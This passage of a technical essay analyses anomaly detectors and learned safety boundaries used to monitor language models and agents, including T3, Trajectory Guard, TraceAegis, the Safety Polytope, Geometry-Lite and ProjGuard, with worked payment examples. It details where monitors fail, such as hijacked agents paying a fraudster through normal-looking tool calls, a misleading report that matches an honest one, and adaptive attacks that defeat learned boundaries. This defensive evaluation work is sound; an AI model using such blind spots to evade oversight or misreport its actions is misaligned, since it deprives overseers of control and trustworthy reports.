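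*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) collected examples of a program's normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising as many of its ordinary functions as possible and by recording it in live use. Deliberate exercise can cover rare but legitimate uses. Live recording shows what people really do, but it may also capture an attack in progress.

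The same method could work on an agent's tool calls. Suppose a detector stores every sequence of three calls that occurs in normal runs. To pay a bill, the office agent reads an email, reads the supplier register, pays, and saves the receipt. This run contributes two sequences, "read email, read register, pay" and "read register, pay, save receipt". If the agent edits the register instead of reading it, neither sequence in the new run will be in the store. Each differs from its closest stored sequence in one position, and the detector can use the number of differing positions as its suspicion score.

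However, when the agent pays the thief a month later, it reads an email, reads the register and pays, exactly as usual. A detector that stores only the names of tools cannot flag the new account number.

### Drawing a boundary around six payments

Most one-class detectors treat each case as a point in space and measure its distance from the safe points. Suppose the office agent has paid Harrow Paper for six orders at roughly £10 a box. A developer describes each payment by the number of boxes delivered, in tens, and the bill, in hundreds of pounds. The six payments become the points (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3), (6, 7), (7, 6) and (8, 8).

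Two new bills arrive. The first is £900 for 90 boxes, a larger order than usual but at the normal price per box. The second is £700 for 30 boxes, more than twice the normal price per box. Separate limits on quantity and total would flag the large order but pass the overcharge, because neither 30 boxes nor £700 is unusual alone.

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest safe example, or more generally to the $k$-th nearest:

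$$s_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 1$, the large order scores 1.4, because it is close to the payment at (8, 8), and the overcharge scores 3.0. To choose a threshold, the developer can measure the distance from each safe payment to its nearest neighbour among the other five. This distance is 1.4 for four of the payments and 2.2 for the other two, so a threshold of 2.5 passes all six. It also passes the large order and flags the overcharge. But the ranking depends on $k$. With $k = 2$, the overcharge still scores 3.0 and the large order scores 3.6, because only one safe payment was nearly as large.

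Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the two numbers vary together:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average safe payment, at (5, 5), and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the safe payments spread in each direction. Their standard deviation is 3 along the line where boxes and cost rise together, but only 0.58 across it. The large order is 5.7 units from the average along this line, or 1.9 standard deviations. The overcharge is only 2.8 units from the average, but across the line, so its distance is 4.9 standard deviations. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance would rank the large order as further from the average. It also depends on the units, so if the developer recorded bills in pounds instead of hundreds of pounds, the number of boxes would barely affect it.

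Another approach looks for the smallest sphere that contains the safe examples, or most of them:

$$\min_{c,\,R,\,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_i - c\rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The sphere has centre $c$ and radius $R$. Each $\xi_i$ allows example $i$ to lie outside the sphere, with a penalty set by $C$, so that a few odd records do not enlarge it. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the smallest circle around all six payments has centre (5, 5) and radius 4.2. The large order falls outside this circle, but the overcharge falls inside it, because the payments lie in a narrow band and a circle around them also covers a lot of empty space.

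A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can follow the band more closely. In its most common form, it scores a new case by its similarity to the safe examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2} - \rho$$

Similarity falls with distance at a rate set by $\gamma$. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the cut-off $\rho$, and the detector flags a case when $f(x)$ is negative. The developer chooses $\nu$, the maximum share of training examples that may fall outside the region. In a simple example, each of the six payments has a weight of 1/6 and $\gamma = 0.25$.

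| Score | 90 boxes for £900 | 30 boxes for £700 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the average | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Distance to the nearest safe payment | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Smallest circle | Outside | Inside |
| Similarity to safe payments (low is suspicious) | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The lowest similarity among the safe payments is 0.26. A cut-off just below 0.26 flags both new bills, while a cut-off of 0.1 flags only the overcharge. The six safe payments cannot show which cut-off is better, because they contain no information about what fraud looks like.

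With more data, developers usually set aside some safe examples and place the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of them. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% as long as the agent's ordinary work stays the same, but coverage still depends on where unsafe actions fall. Embeddings add another difficulty, because the distances between points become more alike when each point is described by a thousand numbers instead of two.

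### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues built the text monitor Trust The Typical (T3) from safe prompts alone. T3 converts each new text into embeddings using three encoder models: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. It then compares these embeddings with those of the safe examples.

T3 does not fit its region to the embeddings directly. It first gives every text a neighbourhood, a ball just large enough to reach its $k$ nearest neighbours. For a safe example, these neighbours are other safe examples. For a new text, they are other new texts. T3 then computes four features for each encoder:

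- Precision records whether the new text falls inside any safe example's neighbourhood.
- Density measures how many safe examples' neighbourhoods it falls inside.
- Recall is the share of safe examples that fall inside the new text's neighbourhood.
- Coverage records whether at least one safe example does.

These uses of "precision", "recall" and "coverage" are unrelated to the error rates of the same names. Three encoders give twelve numbers. T3 fits either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture (a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters) to the numbers that safe texts produce. The final region therefore has twelve dimensions instead of a thousand.

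Recall and coverage depend on which other new texts T3 examines at the same time, and much of its accuracy comes from them. In a test on several benchmarks, a version without them had an FPR@95 of 21% to 35%, while the full version stayed below 2%. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on batches of texts while a chatbot was writing, which slowed the chatbot by at most 6%. But a monitor for one agent often has to decide on a single payment, without a batch to compare it with.

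The results vary widely between benchmarks. All the figures below are for the one-class SVM version.

| Benchmark | AUROC | FPR@95 as reported |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, human resources | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

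On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, T3 did far better than DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful text. DuoGuard's reported FPR@95 was 75.2%. DuoGuard did better on XSTest, which contains safe and unsafe questions with similar wording, such as how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person. Its AUROC there was 0.84, while T3's was close to chance.

The FPR@95 column should give a share of safe prompts, but it probably gives the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, Ganguly and colleagues report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. On OR-Bench, they report 22.17% for the Gaussian mixture version, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. If this reading is right, T3 misses 2% of OffensEval's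 tweets and 88% of XSTest's harmful questions.

### Detecting harm or detecting genre

For most of these tests, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from the benchmark but the safe texts from their own collection, mainly instructions to chatbots. The harmful texts in OffensEval are tweets, which differ from instructions in length, spelling and subject whether or not they are offensive, so a detector could score well on it by recognising tweets.

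Ganguly and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits much of the pattern. T3 scores highest on tweets and on specialised fields such as human resources, and lowest on BeaverTails and XSTest, whose harmful prompts read much like ordinary questions to a chatbot. In another of their tests, the safe texts were mathematics problems and the others were harmless texts about subjects such as philosophy or cooking. Nearly every method, including the older ones, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

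The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. Ganguly and colleagues report that a model trained only on English text detected harmful prompts in more than 14 languages with almost no loss of accuracy. If the safe test prompts were all in English, a detector that flagged all Japanese text would have done equally well on the Japanese prompts. On another benchmark, WildGuardMix, the researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or written in an adversarial style, so flagging a harmless prompt with odd phrasing could count as a success.

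But genre cannot explain all of T3's results. On OR-Bench, T3 still had an AUROC of 0.93, although the safe and toxic prompts both came from the benchmark and T3 had learned from 3,500 of the safe ones. T3 also detected attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, with an AUROC of 0.98, but that test had only 46 harmful prompts and they may share a recognisable style. It would help to test T3 on OffensEval's own inoffensive tweets. If T3 flagged most of those too, its high score on OffensEval would come from genre.

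In their hardest test, Ganguly and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people preferred one reply to the other. They treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method did much better than guessing. They blame the "safe" replies, many of which contain profanity. A rejected reply may also be merely less helpful, so the test is weak evidence about detecting serious harm. But the paper's appendix lists HH-RLHF as one of four sources of the 40,000 safe examples in T3's main tests, so those examples may not have been as safe as Ganguly and colleagues intended.

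### When harmful text looks more typical than safe text

The scores of the older distance methods vary widely with the test. In one comparison on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance 0.733, an advantage one would expect from the example of the six payments. But on the six toxicity benchmarks, Mahalanobis distance scored only between 0.62 and 0.73, and on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, it scored 0.27.

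An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually gives a safe text a higher suspicion score than a harmful one. Nearest-neighbour distance also did worse than guessing on AdvBench, with an AUROC of 0.42, as did seven of nine methods that Ganguly and colleagues adapted from other work, mostly on images. A likely reason is that AdvBench's prompts are short, grammatical commands, such as a request for a tutorial on some crime. They resemble the average chatbot instruction more than many harmless instructions do, since people also ask chatbots about long documents and obscure subjects.

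T3 scored 0.96 on the same prompts, perhaps because of its two batch features. AdvBench's prompts closely resemble one another, so each one's neighbourhood among the test texts would be small and contain few safe examples, which T3 would treat as suspicious. If this explains the score, T3 would lose much of its advantage when harmful prompts arrive one at a time among thousands of ordinary ones.

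The choice of encoder also matters more than Ganguly and colleagues suggest when they say that T3 remains strong with different encoders. In their own test with larger embedding models, the one-class SVM version's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41% with a 4-billion-parameter model and to 40% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both results still beat the older methods, but a developer cannot assume that a newer or larger encoder will preserve a boundary that worked before.

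### Whole runs of an agent

An agent's run is harder to represent than a single text because the order of the steps matters. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried the obvious method of embedding each step, averaging the embeddings, and applying an ordinary anomaly detector to the average.

| Detector | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 43% | 70% | 0.53 |
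| One-class SVM | 45% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 86% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 0.92 |

About 46% of the test runs were faulty, and the runs that the isolation forest or the one-class SVM flagged were no more likely to be faulty than runs picked at random. The variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data, missed over 40% of the faults, but its flags were correct more often.

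Averaging hides two kinds of fault. In a run of ten steps, replacing one step with a dangerous one moves the average by only a tenth of the difference between the two steps. The average also does not depend on the order of the steps, so an agent that checks the supplier register and then pays has the same average as one that pays first and checks afterwards.

Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each step, compresses the plan into 128 numbers. A second network compresses the user's task into another 128. Training minimises

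$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(v_t, v_{+}) - d(v_t, v_{-}) + 1\big) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$$

where $v_t$ represents the task, $v_{+}$ its own plan and $v_{-}$ a plan for some other task. The first term pulls a task towards its own plan and pushes it away from the others, so that a plan that does not suit the task ends up far from it. The second term measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the original steps from the 128 numbers, and it should be larger for a plan whose steps do not follow a familiar order. With only the first term, the F1 score was 0.82 on a validation set. With only the second it was 0.75, and with both it was 0.92.

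Advani trained the model on 5,752 valid plans and no faulty ones. Even the mismatched plans in the first term were valid for other tasks. However, Advani chose the threshold using faulty plans that GPT-5 had written, and GPT-5 wrote the faulty plans in the main test the same way. The 0.92 therefore does not measure performance on an unfamiliar kind of failure. Many of the faults were also merely out of place, such as a search for new apps in a plan to change a customer's phone services.

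Two other test sets came from outside sources. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 faulty runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of agents. Neither set included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything from an unfamiliar source would have scored 100%. Without a false alarm rate, these results are weak evidence that the model recognises new kinds of failure.

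Trajectory Guard's main practical advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, compared with at least 557 for the commercial language models that Advani tested as judges. The best of those models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.95. Trajectory Guard's own F1 score falls from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more, because it compresses every plan into 128 numbers regardless of length.

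### Learning the order of an agent's steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sequence of tool calls explicit, much as Forrest and colleagues did for Unix programs. The system infers from logs of normal runs which tools trigger which others and which can swap places. It breaks each run into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one condition might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

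TraceAegis checks a new run in two stages. It flags the run if a unit has never occurred in that order before. If the order has occurred before, it checks whether the content meets the learned conditions. For example, sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

Liu and colleagues tested these two kinds of anomaly separately. Using the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the system caught 142 of 150 runs with unfamiliar, malicious sequences and 149 of 150 with familiar sequences but wrong content. Without the learned profile, the same model caught 113 and 120. Because the profile came only from normal runs, this is a better test of unforeseen failures than Trajectory Guard's main one. But the test covers a single, regular workflow, and results were weaker with some other language models. In a second workflow, for purchasing,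 a version using the smaller Gemma-3-27B caught only 71% of anomalies.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a software-testing agent at a technology company, where an internal team attacked the agent by planting instructions in a file. The system caught 132 of the 140 runs in which the attack had disturbed the usual sequence. In one, the agent wrote its report before finishing the tests the report was supposed to describe. They give no false alarm rate for this trial.

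TraceAegis suits agents that do the same few jobs repeatedly. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) criticises TraceAegis for needing labelled templates for each scenario. An office agent that rarely does the same task in the same order would produce many unfamiliar but harmless sequences. New logs can also add permitted relations between tools to the profile but never remove old ones. If one fraudulent run gets into the normal logs, TraceAegis will keep treating that run's sequence of calls as normal.

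Other detectors apply the same idea to groups of agents. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns from normal exchanges between agents, with no examples of attacks. It cuts a suspicious agent's links to the others instead of stopping the whole group.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors and related tools for agent runs, including those of Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis. They also audited the evaluation of Skynet, which learns from harmless runs too and whose developers tested it on kinds of anomaly absent from training. But Skynet's safe and unsafe runs came from different sources, which raises the same doubt as T3's tweets and instructions.

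Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in the audit, far more than a firm would normally expect. Trajectory Guard's published precision and coverage imply that it flags about 5% of valid plans. If one run in fifty were faulty, then in every thousand runs it would flag about 18 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

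## Learning a boundary from both safe and unsafe examples

A firm that has recorded some unsafe actions can use them when it fits a region. The algorithm then places the boundary between the safe examples and the unsafe ones, instead of tightly around the safe ones. The recorded unsafe actions largely determine where the boundary lies, though developers may still call the result a safe region. Such a monitor therefore depends on known cases, much as a rule list does.

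Take the six payments to Harrow Paper again, each a point with the number of boxes (in tens) first and the bill (in hundreds of pounds) second. Suppose the developer also labels the overcharge, at (3, 7), as unsafe. One straight boundary separates it from the others:

$$\text{bill} - \text{boxes} \le 2.5$$

The difference is at most 1 for the safe payments and 4 for the overcharge. Suppose somebody tricks the agent into buying 200 boxes that the firm doesn't need, at the usual price, for £2,000. The difference for this payment, at (20, 20), is zero, so it passes. A one-class detector would flag it, because it lies 17 units from the nearest safe payment and the threshold was 2.5. The two-class algorithm had no unsafe example in that direction, so it put no boundary there.

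### The Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, draw boundaries of this kind inside a language model. A polytope is a shape with flat sides. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal representation of the text so far. In two of the three models they tested, this list has 4,096 numbers. A small added network, the concept encoder, converts it into 16,384 numbers, and training pushes most of these towards zero so that each tends to represent a single idea. If $f$ is the converted list, the safe region is

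$$\{\, f : \varphi_k^{\top} f \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,K \,\}$$

Each of the $K$ flat surfaces has a direction $\varphi_k$ and a threshold $\xi_k$, and a text is safe only if it is on the right side of all of them. The payment boundary is a polytope with one surface, where $\varphi = (-1, 1)$ and $\xi = 2.5$.

The idea grew out of a method that needs no unsafe examples. Lindner and colleagues had shown that mixtures of safe behaviours give a cautious estimate of what is safe. This estimate is the smallest flat-sided shape that contains all the safe examples. The shape around the six payments would exclude the order for 200 boxes. But a standard algorithm for finding the shape takes on the order of $N^{d/2}$ steps for $N$ examples of $d$ numbers each, which is $10^{6144}$ steps for 1,000 examples of 4,096 numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore treated the task as classification,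 which a computer can handle but which requires examples labelled as harmful.

Training adjusts the surfaces to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{safe } i}\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+\varphi_k^{\top}f_i-\xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe } i}\big[\kappa-\varphi_{z(i)}^{\top}f_i+\xi_{z(i)}\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first sum penalises any safe example that is not inside every surface by a margin of $\kappa$. The second penalises an unsafe example unless it is outside one assigned surface, $z(i)$, by the same margin. (Two further terms keep the weights small and $f$ mostly zero.) With $\kappa = 1$, the payment boundary has a loss of zero, since the worst safe payment gives $1 + 1 - 2.5 = -0.5$ and the overcharge gives $1 - 4 + 2.5 = -0.5$. If the developer added the 200-box order to the unsafe examples, it would contribute $1 - 0 + 2.5 = 3.5$, and training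 would have to move the surface or use another one.

The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the surface it violates most. If most of the examples end up on a few surfaces, the algorithm moves randomly chosen examples to other surfaces they also violate, as long as this spreads the examples more evenly.

When the finished system checks a text, it calculates $\varphi_k^{\top} f - \xi_k$ for each surface. A positive value means that the text has crossed that surface. The system can then steer the model back by finding the smallest change to its internal numbers that satisfies every constraint:

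$$\min_{h}\; \lVert h_0 - h\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi_k^{\top} f(h) \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $h_0$ is the model's original list of numbers and $h$ is the altered one. The system approximates the solution with 100 small adjustments. The model's remaining layers then use the altered numbers to choose the next word. The system repeats this for every word of the reply, but leaves the numbers unchanged if they are already inside the region.

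### Steering compared with blocking

Chen and colleagues tested the system against nine methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. For each model, they trained the polytope on attacks from three of the most effective methods, then measured how often each of the nine succeeded. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to check whether the defence made them less capable. The last column of the table shows results for a version that uses the same polytope but replaces the model's next word with "Sorry" whenever the text crosses a surface.

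| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, steering | Exam score, no defence | Exam score, steering | Exam score, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

Nearly all of the remaining 11.81% on Qwen2 comes from the "adaptive" attack, which searches for wording that makes the model comply. It succeeded every time, with or without the defence, while the success rates of the other eight attacks fell to an average of 0.8%. Learned boundaries of this sort weaken when an attacker optimises inputs against them.

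Ministral's exam score under blocking is close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the polytope must have flagged a large share of ordinary exam questions. Steering hid these false alarms because a small change to the model's numbers usually left its answer intact. If the polytope were used as a monitor to allow or refuse payments, each false alarm would block a legitimate payment.

Steering made Ministral's replies incoherent under many attacks. An incoherent reply counts as a failed attack, even though a refusal would be more useful. Still, steering with a polytope worked far better than steering with an ordinary neural network of the same size. On Llama2, the network classified texts more accurately (97% against 91%), but steering with it only reduced the success rate of GCG, a strong attack, from 30% to 27%, while steering with the polytope reduced it to 0.4%.

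Some of the attack methods in these tests were absent from training, so the polytope generalises to new ways of asking. However, Chen and colleagues did not leave any kind of harm out of training.

### What each surface detects

Chen and colleagues trained a polytope with 50 surfaces on BeaverTails, which has about 330,000 labelled examples in 14 categories of harm. They used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" for training. To find out what the surfaces had learned, they then hid particular words in texts from the child-abuse category and measured how much each surface's response changed. One surface responded mainly to kidnapping, another mainly to sexual content, and a third most to bullying and somewhat less to violent terms.

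The concept encoder made this specialisation much clearer. Without it, one surface was strongly associated with eight categories. The encoder also reduced the average success rate of seven attack methods on Ministral from 51.5% to 1.7%.

A developer can read such a polytope almost like a rule list, with one surface for kidnapping and another for bullying, except that an algorithm wrote the rules. No surface would have been fitted to catch a new kind of harm that resembled none of the examples. But having separate surfaces for different harms may matter less than it appears. On all BeaverTails categories together, a polytope with a single surface classified 81.2% of texts correctly for Llama2, compared with 82.2% for one with many surfaces, and the gap was at most two percentage points for the other models. Many surfaces hardly ever activated during training.

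A single surface could do so well only if the model represents many kinds of harm similarly, in which case a new kind of harm might also fall on the unsafe side. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by training on 13 of the 14 categories and measuring coverage on the last, but they did not.

### Fewer surfaces and curved ones

Developers who use a polytope have to choose how many surfaces it has. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. When the surfaces started in random directions, the best number ranged from 5 to 25 on Qwen2-1.5B. They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns the model's numbers into a longer list, mostly zeros, from which it can reconstruct the original. They grouped the unsafe examples by these lists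 and pointed the starting surfaces at the centres of the groups.

Two surfaces were then enough to reach roughly 95% to 99% accuracy in 12 of the 13 categories reported for Qwen3.5-9B, a larger and newer model. The shortcut was less reliable elsewhere. On Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy for child abuse was 83% with two surfaces, down from 93% with five randomly started ones. On the version of Qwen3.5-9B without instruction training, accuracy for one category fell to 81%.

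Uehara and colleagues also tried cones in place of flat surfaces. A cone has a tip $a_k$, an axis $\hat\varphi_k$ and an opening angle $\alpha_k$, and a text with features $z$ is unsafe if

$$\angle(z - a_k,\ \hat\varphi_k) < \alpha_k$$

At 90 degrees, the cone becomes a flat surface. A single model covering all 14 categories was 95.6% accurate with cones and 94.0% accurate with a polytope. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to surfaces of unequal scale, which the cone version corrects. They also tried cylinders, which reached 95.0%, though most of them shrank during training until only their flat ends had any effect. The curved shape itself may therefore account for little of the improvement.

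Cones also treat any text outside them as safe, whereas a flat surface rules out everything beyond it, including places where nobody has recorded any harm. Because each cone encloses a group of known harms, cones work like a rule list and should be worse than a flat surface at catching new kinds of harm, though nobody has measured by how much. Uehara and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and harms absent from BeaverTails to future work.

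The check is fast. On 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B, the polytope took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for NemoGuard, a text classifier from Nvidia, not counting the time to run the language model itself. But the polytope added little protection. The undefended model already blocked 82.4% of harmful prompts, and the polytope raised this to 84.1% while lowering the share of helpful prompts allowed through from 96.5% to 89.3%. NemoGuard, checking the model's replies, blocked 83.0% of harmful prompts and allowed 95.5% of helpful ones through.

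### Which cues survive a change of benchmark

Like T3's region, a boundary fitted to labelled examples may depend on the style of a collection rather than on harm. Sim and Park (2026) tested this in *Geometry-Lite* by leaving out one whole benchmark at a time, using seven safety benchmarks and nine language models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters.

Their detector takes the model's internal representation at the end of a prompt and calculates three scores at every layer. The simplest compares the prompt's distance from the average unsafe prompt, $\mu^-$, with its distance from the average safe one, $\mu^+$:

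$$m = \lVert h - \mu^-\rVert - \lVert h - \mu^+\rVert$$

A negative score means the prompt is closer to the unsafe average. The second score makes the same comparison using the eight nearest examples of each type, and the third comes from a linear boundary trained to separate the types. The detector uses 13 numbers to summarise how each score varies across the layers, then combines the resulting 39 numbers in a simple classifier.

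In the table, "familiar" means the training data included other prompts from the same benchmarks. The last two columns average results for the three benchmarks that Sim and Park had designated as hard (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF), each left out of training in turn.

| Cue | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, left out | Coverage at 5% false alarms, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the two averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
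| Nearest examples | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Trained linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The crudest cue, which relies on averages, was the weakest on familiar benchmarks and the strongest on new ones. A trained boundary can exploit any difference between its safe and unsafe training examples, but an average can't be tuned this way. Sim and Park measured how far apart each cue placed safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. On the hard benchmarks, the trained boundary kept 31% of its original separation and the averages kept 95%. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the trained boundary started with far more separation. It ended at 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the averages. When Sim and Park left out each of the seven benchmarks in turn, the trained boundary did slightly better overall, with an AUROC of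 0.882 compared with 0.874.

Almost all of the detector's accuracy came from scoring how far a prompt lies on the unsafe side and in how many layers it does so. Changes in the scores from one layer to the next added almost nothing.

Training on labelled harmful examples helps to separate safe and unsafe texts that look alike. On XSTest, which contains similarly worded safe and unsafe questions, T3's AUROC was only 0.58, while Geometry-Lite reached 0.996 even with XSTest left out of training. Part of this advantage may come from Geometry-Lite's use of a language model's internal numbers instead of a general-purpose embedding.

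A benchmark left out of training can still contain familiar harms. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF share a lead author, so leaving out either one may be less of a change than it seems. Sim and Park did not test the detector on a kind of harm missing from all the training benchmarks, and they used only single prompts, with no agent actions. On the hard benchmarks, even the best cue missed over 60% of unsafe prompts when it flagged 5% of safe ones.

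### Reducing an agent's run to one number

Both the Safety Polytope and Geometry-Lite need access to a model's internal numbers, which a firm that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs only the text an agent writes as it works, and tests it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, in situations where an attacker had planted instructions.

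After each step, ProjGuard counts the words in everything the agent has written so far and packs the counts into 2,048 numbers. It then multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds them up to get a single number, $z_t$. Training chooses the weights so that the average safe and unsafe runs end up far apart relative to the spread within each group. Working with one number also avoids some of the trouble that distance causes among thousands. If $c_0$ is the average position of the safe runs and $c_1$ that of the unsafe ones, the risk score is

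$$\rho_t = \sigma\big(|z_t - c_0| - |z_t - c_1|\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

ProjGuard raises an alert when $\rho_t$ exceeds 0.6, which happens when the run is closer to the unsafe average by more than about 0.41. A stronger model then receives the task, the history and the current screen, and proposes the next action in the agent's place. The agent in these tests ran on GPT-5.2.

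| Protection | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Reported model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 59% | – |
| GPT-5.4 at every step | 2% | 66% | 708 |
| ProjGuard, then GPT-5.4 | 3% | 65% | 6 |
| ProjGuard, then GPT-5.4 mini | 12% | 62% | 12 |
| ProjGuard, then Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 60% | – |

ProjGuard with GPT-5.4 did almost as well as GPT-5.4 at every step. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced unsafe runs to 2% but also reduced completed tasks to 62%. The last two rows use the same monitor with weaker models, and most of the benefit disappears. The 3% therefore depends on both how well ProjGuard detects trouble and how well GPT-5.4 rescues a run. Contreras and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate.

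The savings are hard to judge from the number of calls alone. Contreras and colleagues report that ProjGuard uses 300 tokens (word fragments) per task, or about 50 per call, including the input. But a call that contains a run's history and a screenshot would need far more. The models' average time per step also fell only from 90 seconds to 75.

ProjGuard learned from 196 runs, 14 of them unsafe. With 2,048 weights and so few examples, an algorithm can nearly always find weights that separate the two groups, even if the difference is meaningless. The 784 test runs were new variations on the same 50 tasks, and Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that these may repeat telltale words. They recommend that a future test keep whole tasks out of training.

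A trial on a second benchmark, RiosWorld, is better evidence. Without retraining, 4% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 64% of tasks. But this trial had only 50 tasks and no comparison with an unprotected agent. The attacks were again planted instructions, delivered through pop-ups or misleading text.

Nobody has tested ProjGuard on a kind of harm left out of its training. OS-Harm, the benchmark that supplied the original 50 tasks, could have provided such a test, because it also covers users who deliberately misuse an agent and agents that cause harm by their own mistakes. ProjGuard might miss such harm, because it receives the agent's words but not its actions, and so can catch only harm that changes what the agent writes. If the office agent changed Harrow Paper's bank details and wrote "updated the supplier's record as requested", its words would match those of an honest update.

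## What many dimensions do to distance

ProjGuard reduces each run to one number, but most monitors built on embeddings measure distance across about a thousand numbers. When a developer described each payment to Harrow Paper with two numbers, the overcharge was clearly far from the safe payments. With a thousand numbers, an action can differ sharply from every safe action in one respect and still be about as far from them as they are from each other.

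### One unusual number among 1,024

Suppose a developer describes each action with 1,024 numbers. Among safe actions, each number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the actions form a standard Gaussian cloud. Unsafe actions vary in the same way, except that they average 5 instead of 0 along one direction.

A distance monitor adds up the squares of all the numbers:

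$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{1024}^2$$

For a safe action, each square averages 1 and has a variance of 2. The total therefore averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 1024} \approx 45$. The shift adds $5^2 = 25$, so unsafe actions average 1,049, well within the normal range for safe ones.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor can flag only squared distances above about 1,132, and it catches about 4% of the unsafe actions. Its AUROC is about 0.65, and it would have to flag about 87% of safe actions to catch 95% of unsafe ones. A monitor that measured only distance along the direction of the harm would flag values above 2.33 and catch over 99% of the unsafe actions at the same false alarm rate.

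The next table shows how the distance monitor's coverage falls as the developer adds numbers that have nothing to do with the harm.

| Numbers describing each action | Coverage at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,024 | 4% |

A shift of $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the squared distance, but with $d$ numbers the squared distance already varies randomly by about $\sqrt{2d}$. The shift therefore has to grow with the fourth root of $d$ to stay equally easy to detect. With 1,024 numbers, the shift would have to be about 14 standard deviations for the monitor to catch 95% of unsafe actions at the same false alarm rate.

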